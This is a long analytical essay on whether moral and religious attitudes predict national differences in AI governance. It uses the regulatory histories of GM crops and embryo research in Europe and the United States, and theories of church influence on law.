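# Cultural and Religious Attitudes as Predictors of National Differences in AI Governance

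## The question and what would answer it

Governments often regulate the same technology differently, and a popular explanation is that their citizens hold different moral or religious views about it. People explain much of the history of biotechnology this way, and some expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same pattern. On this view, moral intuitions (quick judgements of right and wrong that people make before, and often without, stating a reason) would differ between countries, so their laws would differ too, and governments would fail to agree on common rules.

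The history of biotechnology policy doesn't fit that account well. In the mid-1990s the United States allowed farmers to grow genetically modified (GM) crops with little dispute, then fought for years over research on human embryos. Britain had the most permissive embryo research policy among Europe's leading scientific powers, but hostility to GM crops was higher there than elsewhere in Europe, as Jasanoff found in *Trading Uncertainties* (2008), a transatlantic comparison of biotechnology rules.

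A single national attitude to technology, enthusiastic in one country and fearful in the other, cannot explain both halves of that contrast. It might explain Germany and Italy, which were wary of both technologies, but not France, which was less restrictive on biomedical research than on GM crops. The moral explanation therefore requires Americans and Britons to hold a separate attitude to each technology. This is plausible, since American stem cell politics grew out of an older quarrel between religious conservatives and secular liberals. But if a country's view of crops is a poor guide to its view of embryos, neither is likely to be much of a guide to its view of AI.

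### Five links

The claim that moral differences will split AI governance is really a chain of five claims:

1. Attitudes to the technology differ between countries.
2. Those differences shape national law.
3. National laws therefore diverge.
4. The divergence blocks harmonization, which means making the rules of different countries the same or compatible.
5. Companies, researchers or customers move to the country with the loosest rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

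Writers on AI tend to assert only one or two links in the causal chain at a time. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) covers the start, arguing that local norms, along with government structures and economic conditions, shape ethical concern about AI, and that this concern affects how societies regulate it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* covers the middle, describing how the European Union, China, American states and dozens of other governments are building incompatible rules. Tshilidzi Marwala comes closest to the whole argument in the United Nations University's March 2026 article *The AI Governance Arbitrage*. He writes that national approaches to AI reflect political systems, economic priorities and societal values, and that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome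 might move their work to another. He names no developer that has done so, and values are only one of his three sources of difference.

Each link can hold or fail separately. The British public rejected GM crops while the British government firmly supported them, so attitudes can differ without the law following. Laws can also diverge where governments profess the same principles. A comparison in ProMarket, an online publication on regulation and competition, sorted Chinese and EU requirements for AI by the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness, and the EU 15%. Under fairness, both demanded non-discrimination and data protection, but China added content moderation and the EU added human oversight. These differences may reflect different values or just different bureaucracies, and a count of requirements cannot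 show which.

Different national laws don't necessarily prevent common rules, either. Marwala himself cites shipping containers and the Basel Accords on banking as cases where countries aligned their standards without merging their legal systems. A company that wants customers in a strict country may also have to follow that country's rules, wherever its offices are.

A chain of five steps like this is less likely to hold than it sounds when told as a story. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The 70% is invented, and fragmentation could still happen another way, but the calculation is a reason to examine each step separately.

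### The technologies and the objections to them

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering, and a GM crop is a crop altered this way. Ordinary breeding crosses plants that can already reproduce together, while genetic engineering can put a gene from a bacterium into maize. Some of these genes let the maize survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill the weeds but not the crop.

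American policy from 1986 treated genetic modification of crops as an extension of older plant breeding. In *The Seeds of Disaster*, a 1998 newspaper article that the royal household later republished, the Prince of Wales (2017), now King Charles III, rejected this view. He wrote that such modification takes mankind into "realms that belong to God, and to God alone", though he made an exception for certain medical uses. He also cited dead ladybirds, genes spreading to a neighbour's field, and BSE ("mad cow disease"), which had taken British regulators by surprise. The article combines religious and practical objections, and it would be hard to say which did more to persuade his readers.

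An embryo is what a fertilised egg becomes in its first weeks of development. Embryonic stem cells come from donated embryos, four or five days old, that began in a fertility clinic's laboratory, according to *Stem Cell Basics*, a primer from the US National Institutes of Health. At that age the embryo is a hollow ball with a clump of about 30 cells inside, which researchers extract. The embryo is about the size of the dot on a printed "i", according to A Closer Look at Stem Cells' *Embryonic Stem Cells*, and the extracted cells can turn into every type of cell in the body, which raises hopes of using them to repair hearts or nerves.

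People object to the research because taking the cells normally destroys the embryo. If the embryo already has human dignity, a worth that nobody may trade away for someone else's benefit, then no cure justifies the research. Germany's constitutional court holds that this dignity begins when egg and sperm fuse. Someone who sees the embryo as only a cluster of cells would say that destroying it harms no one.

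Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, images and code instead of writing out rules for them. Because the models are general-purpose, the same one can draft a contract, write software or help an army choose targets. Moral objections concern what people hand over to the machine, above all decisions about life and death, rather than embryos or altered organisms. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Killing without human control had the least support in every country. People who objected to it on principle mostly did not reject the other uses.

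*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint on four applications of AI, suggests instead that people moralize AI as a whole. Answers about the four applications were correlated closely enough that a single underlying moral attitude explained them best. The question remains open, and it matters a lot for forecasting national laws. If people moralize only particular uses, an objection to autonomous weapons will not lead to a law on chatbots.

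Critics of all these technologies accuse scientists of "playing God". Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, tested whether people who see a technology this way also tend to find it immoral. One group of Americans rated how much each of 19 scientific procedures involved playing God, and a separate group rated how morally acceptable each was. Procedures that the first group rated higher for playing God tended to be less acceptable to the second (a correlation of −0.50, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In another study, 365 people made both judgements. The correlation was −0.45 for GMOs, −0.43 for childhood vaccination and −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously.

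How religious the participants were did not explain these links, so the intuition could be common even in an avowedly secular country. Playing God also overlaps only partly with interference in nature. Participants saw car exhaust as tampering with nature but not as playing God, and airline bosses fixing prices as playing God but not as tampering with nature. The participants were all Americans recruited online, so the studies don't show whether countries differ.

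### Concern, objection and the wish for rules

Surveys measure three attitudes that are easy to confuse. Concern is the expectation of harm, moral objection is the judgement that a practice is wrong, and the wish for regulation is the desire for the law to control it. A nervous air passenger expects harm and probably wants flying regulated, but does not think it is wrong. Plenty of vegetarians think eating meat is wrong but want no law against it.

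Public support for regulating AI does not always come with a preference for cautious rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, conducted in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. When asked to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals, respondents in six of the countries clearly preferred those that put safety ahead of innovation. In China, despite the strong support for regulation, that preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

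Concern about AI can even go along with support for it. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of military AI, but found that they were more supportive. Some respondents may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own side should have it. A forecaster who assumed that people worried about AI want it restrained would have wrongly predicted these respondents' views on military AI.

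Moral objection is harder to identify, because people who think something is wrong usually also think it is harmful. Researchers therefore look for absolutist opposition, where people say they would oppose something however large its benefits. In a survey of Americans, Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% opposed the technology and that 71% of those opponents, or 45% of all respondents, wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. A published reply, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, disputes this interpretation, arguing that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value.

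The reply has a point about the survey question, since someone who does not believe in the benefits may readily agree to "whatever the benefits". But absolutists in the survey were more easily disgusted than other opponents, which fits a gut reaction better than a calculation. The 45% is probably best treated as an upper limit on principled opposition.

### What a predictor has to do

A predictor is anything whose value helps to forecast something else, whether or not it is a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a statistics textbook, similarly distinguishes explanatory models, which test a theory about causes, from predictive models, which forecast new observations. A diplomat needs to know which kind of model she has. If she knows only that strict AI laws tend to appear in devout countries, she can guess who will object to a treaty,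 but she has no reason to think that meeting the religious objection would change anyone's vote.

A factor that predicts individuals' attitudes to AI does not necessarily predict differences between countries. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of 24 national samples, found that general optimism about science and technology was the clearest predictor of a favourable view of AI. It also warns that the values that distinguish a society may not be the ones that divide its members over AI. Religion, for example, might distinguish two countries without predicting who favours AI within either.

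National attitudes must meet four conditions to count as a predictor of national law. First, they must differ between countries before the law exists. Laws can make a practice familiar, and people judge familiar practices less harshly. Waytz and Young found that people condemned a novel scientific practice more than an established one, and that reminding people of an existing case of playing God made them less concerned about other cases. A survey taken ten years after legalisation may therefore be measuring the law's effect.

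This weakens much of the evidence on GM food, including the finding in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) that most opponents were absolutist in France (93.1%), Germany (87.4%) and the United States (81.3%). People in these countries have lived under different rules for decades, so the survey cannot show what they thought beforehand. The figures are also percentages of opponents, so they don't show how common opposition is in each country. Still, the opposition looks similar in character across countries with quite different laws.

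Attitudes must also match the direction of the law, so that the more opposed public gets the stricter rules. Testing this requires comparing countries. The United States had a permissive law on GM food even though 45% of Americans took an absolutist line on it, but this would still fit the prediction if the share had been far higher wherever the law was strict. Cases where a government overrode its own public are harder to reconcile with the prediction. Britain did so on GM crops, and *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) gives the example of President George W. Bush's limits on federal money for stem cell research, which most polls showed to be out of step with the majority. On AI, Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which stresses innovation and market-led governance, to be the least consistent with what the public wants, including the American public.

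The third requirement is that attitudes explain something that rival causes do not. If a country's farm lobby and export interests already account for its law, a moral explanation that fits equally well adds nothing. This is the hardest requirement to test because there are few countries to compare and they differ in many ways.

Finally, attitudes must last long enough to be useful predictors, because laws take years to write and treaties take longer. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion on AI regulation to shift as people experience the technology's effects. If they are right, this year's survey may be a poor predictor of the law in 2032.

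### Rival causes

Five other factors could make national laws differ even if moral attitudes had no effect. The most obvious is industry interests. A country whose firms sell a technology has a reason to permit it, and American companies were among the first to develop and market GM plants. Trade protection has the opposite effect, because a government can block imports that threaten local producers and call the barrier a safety rule.

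Political institutions determine whose objections count. In the United States, private clinics largely choose which embryo tests to sell, whereas in Britain a national authority licenses the clinics. Two publics with identical views could therefore end up with different rules. Trust in regulators also matters, because most people cannot check a safety claim themselves. British officials said that mad cow disease posed no threat to humans, turned out to be wrong, and then had to reassure the same public about GM food.

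Security competition, the fear that a rival state will gain a military edge, hardly figured in the dispute over crops but may matter a great deal for AI. In five of Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, respondents preferred international to national regulation of AI. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they showed no clear preference. Security competition seems to influence AI governance partly through public opinion, so readers could mistake its effect on survey answers for the effect of culture.

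Jasanoff would go further and doubt that anyone can separate attitudes from institutions. She explains the biotechnology laws through political culture, meaning long-standing national habits about who bears the risks of innovation, which experts to believe and what counts as proof. She rejects protectionism, economic interest and public misunderstanding of science as sufficient explanations. On this view, it is a bit artificial to ask what attitudes add to institutions, or the reverse.

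Her British case suggests that the parts of the package sometimes vary separately. The same political culture produced a trusted settlement on embryos and a revolt over crops, and one difference between the two was a recent food scandal.

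## How moral and religious attitudes become law

Morality policy is law on matters such as abortion or embryo research, where the dispute is more over basic values than money. Countries with similar religious populations often have different morality policies, so moral attitudes don't pass directly into law. More than 90% of people in both Ireland and Italy describe themselves as Catholic, and over half in each country attend services more than once a month. Yet Italy's parliament legalised abortion in 1978, while Irish voters wrote a ban into their constitution in 1983.

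### From opinion to statute

An issue first has to become salient, meaning enough people think it needs a political decision. Many moral issues never do, because doctors, researchers or officials settle them as routine matters. GM crops reached American farms with little dispute, although a large minority of Americans later told pollsters they would ban the technology whatever its benefits.

Someone then has to frame the issue as a moral one, since embryo research can just as easily be treated as a question of medical progress or patient safety. *Weapons of the Meek* (Anna Grzymala-Busse, 2016), a study of church influence in 29 predominantly Christian countries, scored framing and policy outcomes separately, and in Italy the two mostly didn't match. Italian politicians adopted the Catholic Church's language on abortion but kept a liberal law. The church failed to persuade them that stem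 cell research was akin to abortion, but parliament restricted the research anyway.

A moral frame also needs a party or church to bring it into politics, and a church may decline to do so. *Shunning Direct Intervention* (2016) describes how Portugal's bishops gave no support to parties or grassroots anti-abortion groups between 1998 and 2010, while Spain's bishops took a quite different approach. The two churches had historically similar relations with the state, so that history alone would not have predicted the difference.

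Finally, institutions such as parliaments, courts and referendums can pass or block a bill. Blocking a bill can leave a technology unrestricted. In the late 1990s Catholic members of the Italian parliament vetoed a bioethics bill because they thought that regulating an immoral practice would make the state a party to it. The church preferred no law to a lenient one. The result was looser than a lenient law would have been, because for several years Italy had no law and doctors were free to implant embryos in women past the menopause.

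### Churches as veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis distinguished institutional veto players, such as a second chamber of parliament, from partisan ones, such as a party whose votes keep a coalition in office. Because a church in a democracy is neither, Simon Fink proposed another type in *Churches as societal veto players* (2009), the societal veto player, which has no formal vote but can block change by mobilising people.

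A church needs three things to influence law in this way. It must be able to mobilise people through protests, petitions or affiliated organisations. The government must know what the church wants. The church must also be united, because a threat from the bishops puts little pressure on the government if half the clergy are campaigning for the other side.

These conditions suggest why Catholicism might matter even if individual Catholics are no stricter than their neighbours. The Catholic Church has one published doctrine on embryos and a hierarchy to defend it, whereas Protestant churches are separate bodies that often disagree, including on stem cell research. A correlation between Catholic populations and strict laws could therefore reflect the Church's organisation as much as its members' beliefs.

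Fink's idea is hard to test because a government that expects a fight may drop its bill before anyone protests, so a powerful church and an absence of demand for reform can look the same from outside. The idea also explains why laws persist better than it explains why they are strict. A veto preserved strict abortion laws because the old law was usually a ban, but with a new technology there may be no law to preserve, as Italian Catholics discovered.

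Poland raises another difficulty. *Not So Much Societal*, a study of Polish abortion and fertility law, argues that the church there often tries to influence parties and state bodies directly rather than through society. Potz (2019), in *Veto Players and Stakeholders*, compares Polish and American religious groups, looking at how many points of access the political system offers and at each group's resources, leadership and cohesion. That seems a better approach, since a church that helps draft laws has little need to organize protests.

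### Religion against its rivals

Fink had earlier tried to measure how much religion matters. *Live and let…?* (2005) measured and sought to explain the strictness of embryo research laws in 21 countries. The later version, *Politics as Usual or Bringing Religion Back In?* (Fink, 2008), compared religion with parties, institutions and economic interests as explanations. Its hypotheses were that a large share of Catholics or a strong Christian democratic party would make the law stricter, economic interests in the research would make it looser, and institutions with many veto players would make any change harder.

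The strictness of a law is hard to express as a number. A scale for embryo research laws has to rank a total ban, a law that permits research only on imported cells, and a law that permits research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The order is fairly obvious, but the distances between the steps are a matter of judgement, and a regression treats them as measured quantities.

Some studies did support the religious explanation. Mondo and Close (2018), in *Morality politics in the European parliament*, cite Fink's study among those that found that Catholic societies generally adopt more conservative morality policies than Protestant ones. The tendency has large exceptions. *The impact of religion on human embryonic stem cell regulations* compares Britain, Germany and the United States, which it counts as predominantly Protestant but whose rules differ widely. (Germany's inclusion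 is doubtful, because it has about as many Catholics as Protestants.) The article also lists the Netherlands and Canada, along with Italy and Austria, as countries where Catholicism is the largest denomination.

A sample of 21 countries is too small to separate four explanations with much confidence. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.43 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a study could easily miss a moderate but real influence. The explanations also overlap, because Christian democratic parties tend to be strong where there are many Catholics. If the correlation between those two factors were 0.8, the margin of error on each one's estimated effect would be about two-thirds wider than if they were unrelated, as though the sample had shrunk from 21 countries to fewer than eight.

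The 21 laws also aren't independent of each other, because governments copy each other's statutes and the Catholic Church has the same doctrine everywhere. Fink's result is decent evidence that religion is one of the causes, but it can't support a precise estimate of how much stricter a law becomes with each additional 10% of the population that is Catholic.

### Where parties already divide over religion

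The "two worlds" thesis of Isabelle Engeli, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Lars Thorup Larsen (2012) implies that Christian democratic parties tend to avoid moral questions, such as those about embryos, although they might be expected to raise them. These parties want the votes of both secular people and churchgoers. Their secular opponents gain by raising such questions, because the Christian democrats must then take a position that disappoints some of those voters.

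Moral issues become party conflicts in the "religious world", where politics is already divided between religious and secular parties, as in the Netherlands. In the "secular world", which includes Britain and Denmark, no major party stands to gain much from such a fight. Leaders there often let members of parliament vote by conscience, and an issue may cause little party conflict even when people feel strongly about it. On this account, the level of religious belief matters less than whether parties have already organised around it. Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen, in *How Religion Becomes Political or Unpolitical*, similarly interpret America's "culture wars" as conflicts over how much weight politics should give to religious and to secular values.

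The thesis predicts whether there will be conflict better than it predicts which side will win. Germany and the Netherlands both have Christian democratic parties, but Germany's embryo law is much stricter. The Dutch Christian Democrats held strong views on protecting embryos in the 1980s but later lost the power and the motivation to act on them.

The United States fits this pattern awkwardly because it has no Christian democratic party. However, AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, describes US stem cell politics as a struggle between religious and secular forces that goes back to the abortion disputes of the 1980s. An existing political division over religion seems to be what matters, whatever the parties call themselves.

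Not all objections to embryo research are religious. When the European Parliament debated a 2002 research budget that would fund some stem cell work, the opponents included Green members as well as conservatives, although the Greens were generally liberal on abortion. Mondo and Close interviewed 13 current and former members of that parliament, and most thought nationality was the best predictor of votes on moral issues. The sample is small, and conservatives were especially reluctant to talk. If the interviewees are right, parties with the same label can take different positions on moral issues in different countries.

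### Access behind closed doors

Grzymala-Busse argues that churches get most of what they want through institutional access rather than through voters or parties. She means a direct share in policymaking, such as a seat on a joint commission with parliament, formal consultation on bills, a say in appointments, or control of state-funded schools and hospitals. Alliances with parties are riskier for a church, because the party may lose the election or break its promise, and the church looks partisan either way. Most people, including many church members, dislike churches meddling in politics, so working quietly through institutions harms a church less than campaigning publicly.

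Governments grant this access when they fear losing power and the church has high moral authority, which for Grzymala-Busse means that the public sees it as representing the nation, not merely that many people attend. Her 2014 draft models this bargain. A government has a probability *p* of surviving a crisis alone. Church support removes a fraction *m* of the remaining risk, raising the chance of survival by (1 − *p*) × *m*, and *m* is larger for a church with more moral authority. If the government loses *A* by sharing policymaking, on a scale where holding office is worth 1, it gains from the deal only when (1 − *p*) × *m* exceeds *A*.

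If *m* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.2, a government with a 40% chance of surviving alone gains 0.3 from church support. This is more than *A*, so it should accept the deal. One with a 90% chance gains only 0.05 and should refuse.

Ireland in 1922 resembled the first government. The new state badly needed legitimacy, and the church had long been tied to Irish nationalism. The church gained control of schools, hospitals and much of the welfare system, and a future archbishop of Dublin helped to draft the 1937 constitution. In Italy, the Vatican had opposed national unification, so the church could not claim to speak for the nation. It relied instead on an alliance with the Christian Democrats, who governed for decades but failed to stop the legalisation of divorce and abortion. The church's main modern success, a restrictive law on assisted reproduction and embryo research that survived a 2005 referendum,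 came after the alliance collapsed.

To compare more countries, Grzymala-Busse scored churches on five issues: abortion, divorce, religious education, same-sex marriage and stem cell research. On each issue, churches earned one point for setting the terms of the debate and another for getting the policy they wanted. The scores below run from 0 to 10, and the survey figures date from 1995 to 2008.

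| Country | Say the main religion is important to national identity | Say religious organisations should not influence politics | Church influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 84% | 76% | 9 |
| Ireland | 58% | 72% | 8 |
| United States | 66% | 51% | 7 |
| Italy | 52% | 68% | 4 |
| Bulgaria | 76% | 79% | 3 |
| Portugal | 66% | 89% | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 65% | 1 |
| Sweden | 17% | 52% | 0 |

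Public demand for church influence doesn't explain the scores. Americans and Swedes were about equally likely to reject such influence, yet their countries score near opposite ends of the scale. In a regression on 24 countries, churches with institutional access scored 2.2 points higher than those without, after controlling for attendance, national income, public demand, moral authority and the share of Catholics. Raising the share of Catholics from zero to 100% would add less than one point, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Alliances with parties had no detectable effect.

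This doesn't necessarily contradict Fink, who was explaining how strict the laws were rather than how much influence churches had. A secular government can pass a strict embryo law for its own reasons, and that law would not count as church influence in Grzymala-Busse's index.

The result on access is also less robust than it first looks. Dropping public demand from the regression let her include four more countries, and the advantage fell from 2.2 points to 1.3. Access accounted for only 28% of the estimated effect of moral authority, so most of that effect must work through something else. On her measure of moral authority, shown in the first column of the table, Ireland scores just six points higher than Italy, even though moral authority is supposed to be the decisive difference between them.

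The finding on party alliances has another problem under her own theory. If weak churches are the ones that form alliances, these could help them a good deal and still show no correlation with influence, because those churches started with less of it. The United States also complicates the finding. She expects alliances to be more common there because no single church can speak for the whole nation, yet religious influence is among the highest in the sample.

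Grzymala-Busse probably also underrates public opinion. A voter can resent bishops' involvement in politics and still agree with them about abortion. The share of Irish people who thought abortion never or almost never justifiable fell from 84% in 1981 to 55% in 2011, and she treats the unchanged law as a sign that policy no longer matched opinion. But 55% is still a majority. Irish voters repealed the ban in 2018, four years after her data end. Under her scoring rules, the repeal would remove the church's policy point on abortion and lower Ireland's score from 8 to 7. Italy supports her view better, because the equivalent share there rose from 33% to 50% between 1990 and 2010 and no new restrictions followed.

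### How countries test what they are told

Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemology" for the kind of proof and justification that a country's citizens expect from their government. Americans expect opponents to challenge expert claims openly, often in court, and officials respond with science and numbers. Britons prefer evidence that ordinary people can see for themselves. Germans expect a commission that represents every serious viewpoint. Citizens accept policies justified in the way they expect and resist others.

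Embryo research in Britain is her best example. An official committee recommended allowing research for up to about 14 days, when a faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. Most biologists regarded development as continuous. But anyone could understand the streak and see it with a microscope, and nearly all sides accepted it as the limit.

Jasanoff's explanation of that settlement is persuasive, but it is much weaker as a way of predicting laws because she worked backwards from outcomes she already knew. She suggests that the German habit of including everyone may account for the country's caution, and perhaps also for its ability to accommodate "sometimes quite radical change". Because the theory fits both outcomes, a forecaster can't use it to determine which to expect.

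Britain's attempt to rescue GM crops comes closer to a real test of Jasanoff's account. The government arranged farm-scale trials and a national consultation, which seem to be the kind of visible evidence she says Britons want. These led to a longer public discussion of what scientists didn't know. Jasanoff could fairly reply that good evidence needn't be reassuring, but that means knowing the national style of proof was not enough to predict the public's verdict.

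For American stem cell research, she cites a different cause, the old polarisation between Christian fundamentalists and secular liberals. In her account, scepticism about biotechnology arose in the United States mainly where a political conflict already existed, and the authority of science prevailed elsewhere. This generalisation is useful and close to the two worlds thesis.

Civic epistemology might still predict the form of a debate. Before a new technology arrives, researchers could record a prediction that American officials will defend their policy with risk calculations and German officials with an inclusive commission, then check whether they do. That would be a fair test of the theory, though it would do little to predict how strict either country's law will be.

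### What a forecaster would need to know

A country's religious composition is a poor guide to its laws unless one also knows whether political parties already fight over religion and whether a church has a place inside government. Poland and Croatia are about equally Catholic, but Polish bishops have sat on a joint commission with the state since the communist period. Croatia's church, though widely admired, gained no such access in the 1990s because the new government faced a war that the church could not mediate. Grzymala-Busse scores Poland at 7 and Croatia at 4.

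Timing also matters. *Toward the permissive society?* traces five moral issues through 24 Western democracies since the Second World War and finds that laws have generally become more permissive, though wide differences remain. How far a country has moved in that direction may matter as much as its denomination. Churches also keep access longest on issues where they already have it. After child abuse scandals destroyed much of the Irish church's moral authority in the 1990s, politicians kept deferring to it on embryos, where it still sat on hospital ethics boards. It lost on same-sex marriage, a newer issue on which it had no such position.

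This is a reason for some caution about how much religious campaigning will influence AI policy. The access that churches kept is mostly in schools and hospitals, which gave them a say in embryo research but does not extend to most decisions about frontier AI. To influence those decisions, a church would probably have to rely on public persuasion or party allies, the two routes that Grzymala-Busse found least effective.

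## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Churches have had little official say over farming, so the dispute over GM crops shows how attitudes to a technology affect law when organised religion is mostly absent. The United States and Europe began with similar scientific advice but adopted very different rules. The legal split began before the public controversy, which suggests that the controversy did not cause it.

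### Judging the plant or the method

In the mid-1980s, governments in Europe and the United States broadly agreed that experts should assess GMOs case by case for physical risks. *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) uses laws, official papers and 57 interviews to trace how regulation developed after that.

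The American government set out its approach in 1986 in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and agencies. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a GM crop might be a plant pest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate crops that make their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would invite companies to show that their foods were safe. In 1992 the FDA added that it would treat food from GM plants like any other food, with no special label, unless the food differed in some important way.

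This is product-based regulation, in which the characteristics of the finished plant determine how much scrutiny it gets. The old laws didn't always suit the new crops. Congress had written the EPA's laws for chemical pesticides, and in 2004 a scientist at the agency complained to an interviewer of trying to fit "a square peg into a round hole". But companies knew roughly what regulators would ask of them, and GM crops reached American farms quickly.

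Europe chose process-based regulation, in which the method used to make a plant determines whether it needs approval as a genetically modified organism (GMO). A 1990 directive required approval before anyone released or sold an organism made by certain genetic engineering techniques. For example, a breeder could make maize that survives a weedkiller by irradiating seeds and selecting a mutant, while a laboratory could make maize that survives the same weedkiller by inserting a gene. In Europe only the second plant needs approval as a GMO, even if the two behave identically in the field.

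Public attitudes had some influence even at this stage, at least in Germany. Politicians there remembered the fights over nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s and feared a similar one over genetic engineering. They set up a parliamentary commission on the subject, and a law followed in 1990. Britain had until then been about as permissive as the United States, and it wrote the European directive into its own law with little controversy.

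A process-based law doesn't have to be strict, since officials can approve every application. Ely and colleagues argue that Europe's law mattered because it gave opponents an opening. Each new GM crop required a public decision under a law that already classed it as novel and possibly risky, so campaigners had something definite to oppose. American campaigners had to argue about particular hazards, often in court, and they sometimes won. Pressure from environmental groups and a lawsuit with 73 plaintiffs led the EPA to make farmers take steps to stop insects becoming resistant to the insecticide in GM crops. This was a real restriction, but a much smaller one than blocking the crops.

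### Mad cow disease and the halt to approvals

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef infected with BSE, after years of saying that the beef was safe. Trust in government and scientific experts had collapsed by the time foods containing unlabelled GM ingredients reached British supermarkets that year. Many of these ingredients came from American GM soybeans, which exporters had not separated from the ordinary crop, so shoppers could not easily avoid them.

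Even so, the backlash took nearly three years to develop. According to *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000), a trade magazine's report on a London conference, press coverage peaked over ten days in February 1999, and major retailers refused to stock GM products. By then, researchers had been working on the technology for about 20 years.

Other European governments were meanwhile blocking new approvals without passing a law. The EU stopped approving new GM crops after 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up further approvals until stricter rules were in place. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* quotes Joschka Fischer, then German foreign minister, on European consumers: "It does not matter what research shows; they just do not want it." This closely matches absolutist opposition, though it comes from a Green politician and not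 from a survey.

A new directive in 2001 widened the risk assessment to include indirect effects on the environment, and two regulations in 2003 required companies to label genetically modified products and keep records tracing them from farm to shop. Approvals resumed in 2004. By then the United States and two other exporters had filed complaints against the EU at the World Trade Organization.

Several points favour the BSE explanation. The United States had no comparable food scandal, and the timing fits. According to the trade publication Just Food, a paper by the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel described the BSE scandal as opening a "political window" for opponents of new food technology. The explanation also helps with the British puzzle, because a failure by food regulators gave people no particular reason to distrust the authority that licensed embryo research.

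The BSE explanation works less well outside Britain. Austria did not find its first case of BSE until 2001, yet more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997. Germany had passed its law on genetic engineering six years before the British announcement. There was probably some backlash spillover, in which a scandal in one country damages support for a technology in another. But BSE seems a better explanation of why British officials couldn't calm the public than of why so many Europeans objected in the first place.

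### What people thought

Europeans were already more hostile than Americans to GM food at the start of the dispute, and had less trust in the people regulating it. *Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared European and American surveys from 1996 and 1997, and also analysed press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. The surveys came before the halt to approvals and the intense press coverage of 1999, so neither can have caused the difference. But they came after the 1990 directive, and several years of regulation that treated GM crops as a special hazard may have encouraged people to see them that way.

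*Biotechnology and the European public*, by Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, reports a later European survey that found widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe but favourable attitudes to medical uses of genetic engineering. People who thought that altering genes was wrong in itself should have objected to both. Some may have made an exception for medicine, as the Prince of Wales did, but then the size of the benefit was affecting their judgement.

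Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) suggested in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that many Europeans rejected GM food less because they feared it than because they saw no point in it. That is a sensible reaction to the crops on offer. Two traits, tolerance of weedkiller and resistance to insects, account for 99% of the area planted with GM crops. Both can help farmers, but shoppers get roughly the same maize as before. Without a visible benefit, even a small doubt about safety is enough to put people off.

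The American evidence on absolutist opposition is harder to reconcile with American law. Scott, Inbar and Rozin's 2016 survey classified 45% of respondents as absolutists, in a sample that matched the American population on age, gender and income. Respondents who felt more disgust at eating GM food were more likely to want legal restrictions, even when the researchers controlled for perceived risks and benefits. If moral intuition influences law, it should produce this kind of support for restrictions.

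American farmers were growing GM crops on a large scale by about 2000. *More than a Food Fight*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that over half of the soybean crop, a quarter of the maize and more than 70% of the cotton came from GM seed. According to Lynch and Vogel, about 60% of the food in American shops came from biotechnology by the end of 1999, and they saw little sign of a broad consumer backlash.

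A 2016 survey can't show whether opposition was already common when the law took shape. If it was, two facts would help explain why it had so little effect. The 1986 framework needed no vote in Congress, so no member had to defend a vote for it at an election. And without labels, people didn't know when they were eating GM food, which weakens disgust as a political force.

After years of campaigning by opponents of genetically modified crops, a Vermont law requiring labels took effect in July 2016. About two weeks later, Congress passed a national labelling law to prevent states from setting different rules. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont complained that it passed "with no committee process, no debate or amendment process". The national law was the opponents' main success at that level after three decades of permissive law, but it does not affect whether regulators consider a crop safe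 or let farmers grow it.

### Food traditions, supermarkets and trade

Europeans' concern for food, and especially for where it comes from, may have made them receptive to the campaign against GM food, but something else must explain the timing of Europe's change in policy. This popular cultural explanation is probably partly right, since a French cheesemaker has more reason than an Iowa maize farmer to worry about what customers think of the local soil. But food traditions change too slowly to account for such a fast change in policy. France sponsored a GM maize for European approval in the mid-1990s, and by 1999 it was among the five governments holding up approvals, although French attitudes to food had presumably changed little in between.

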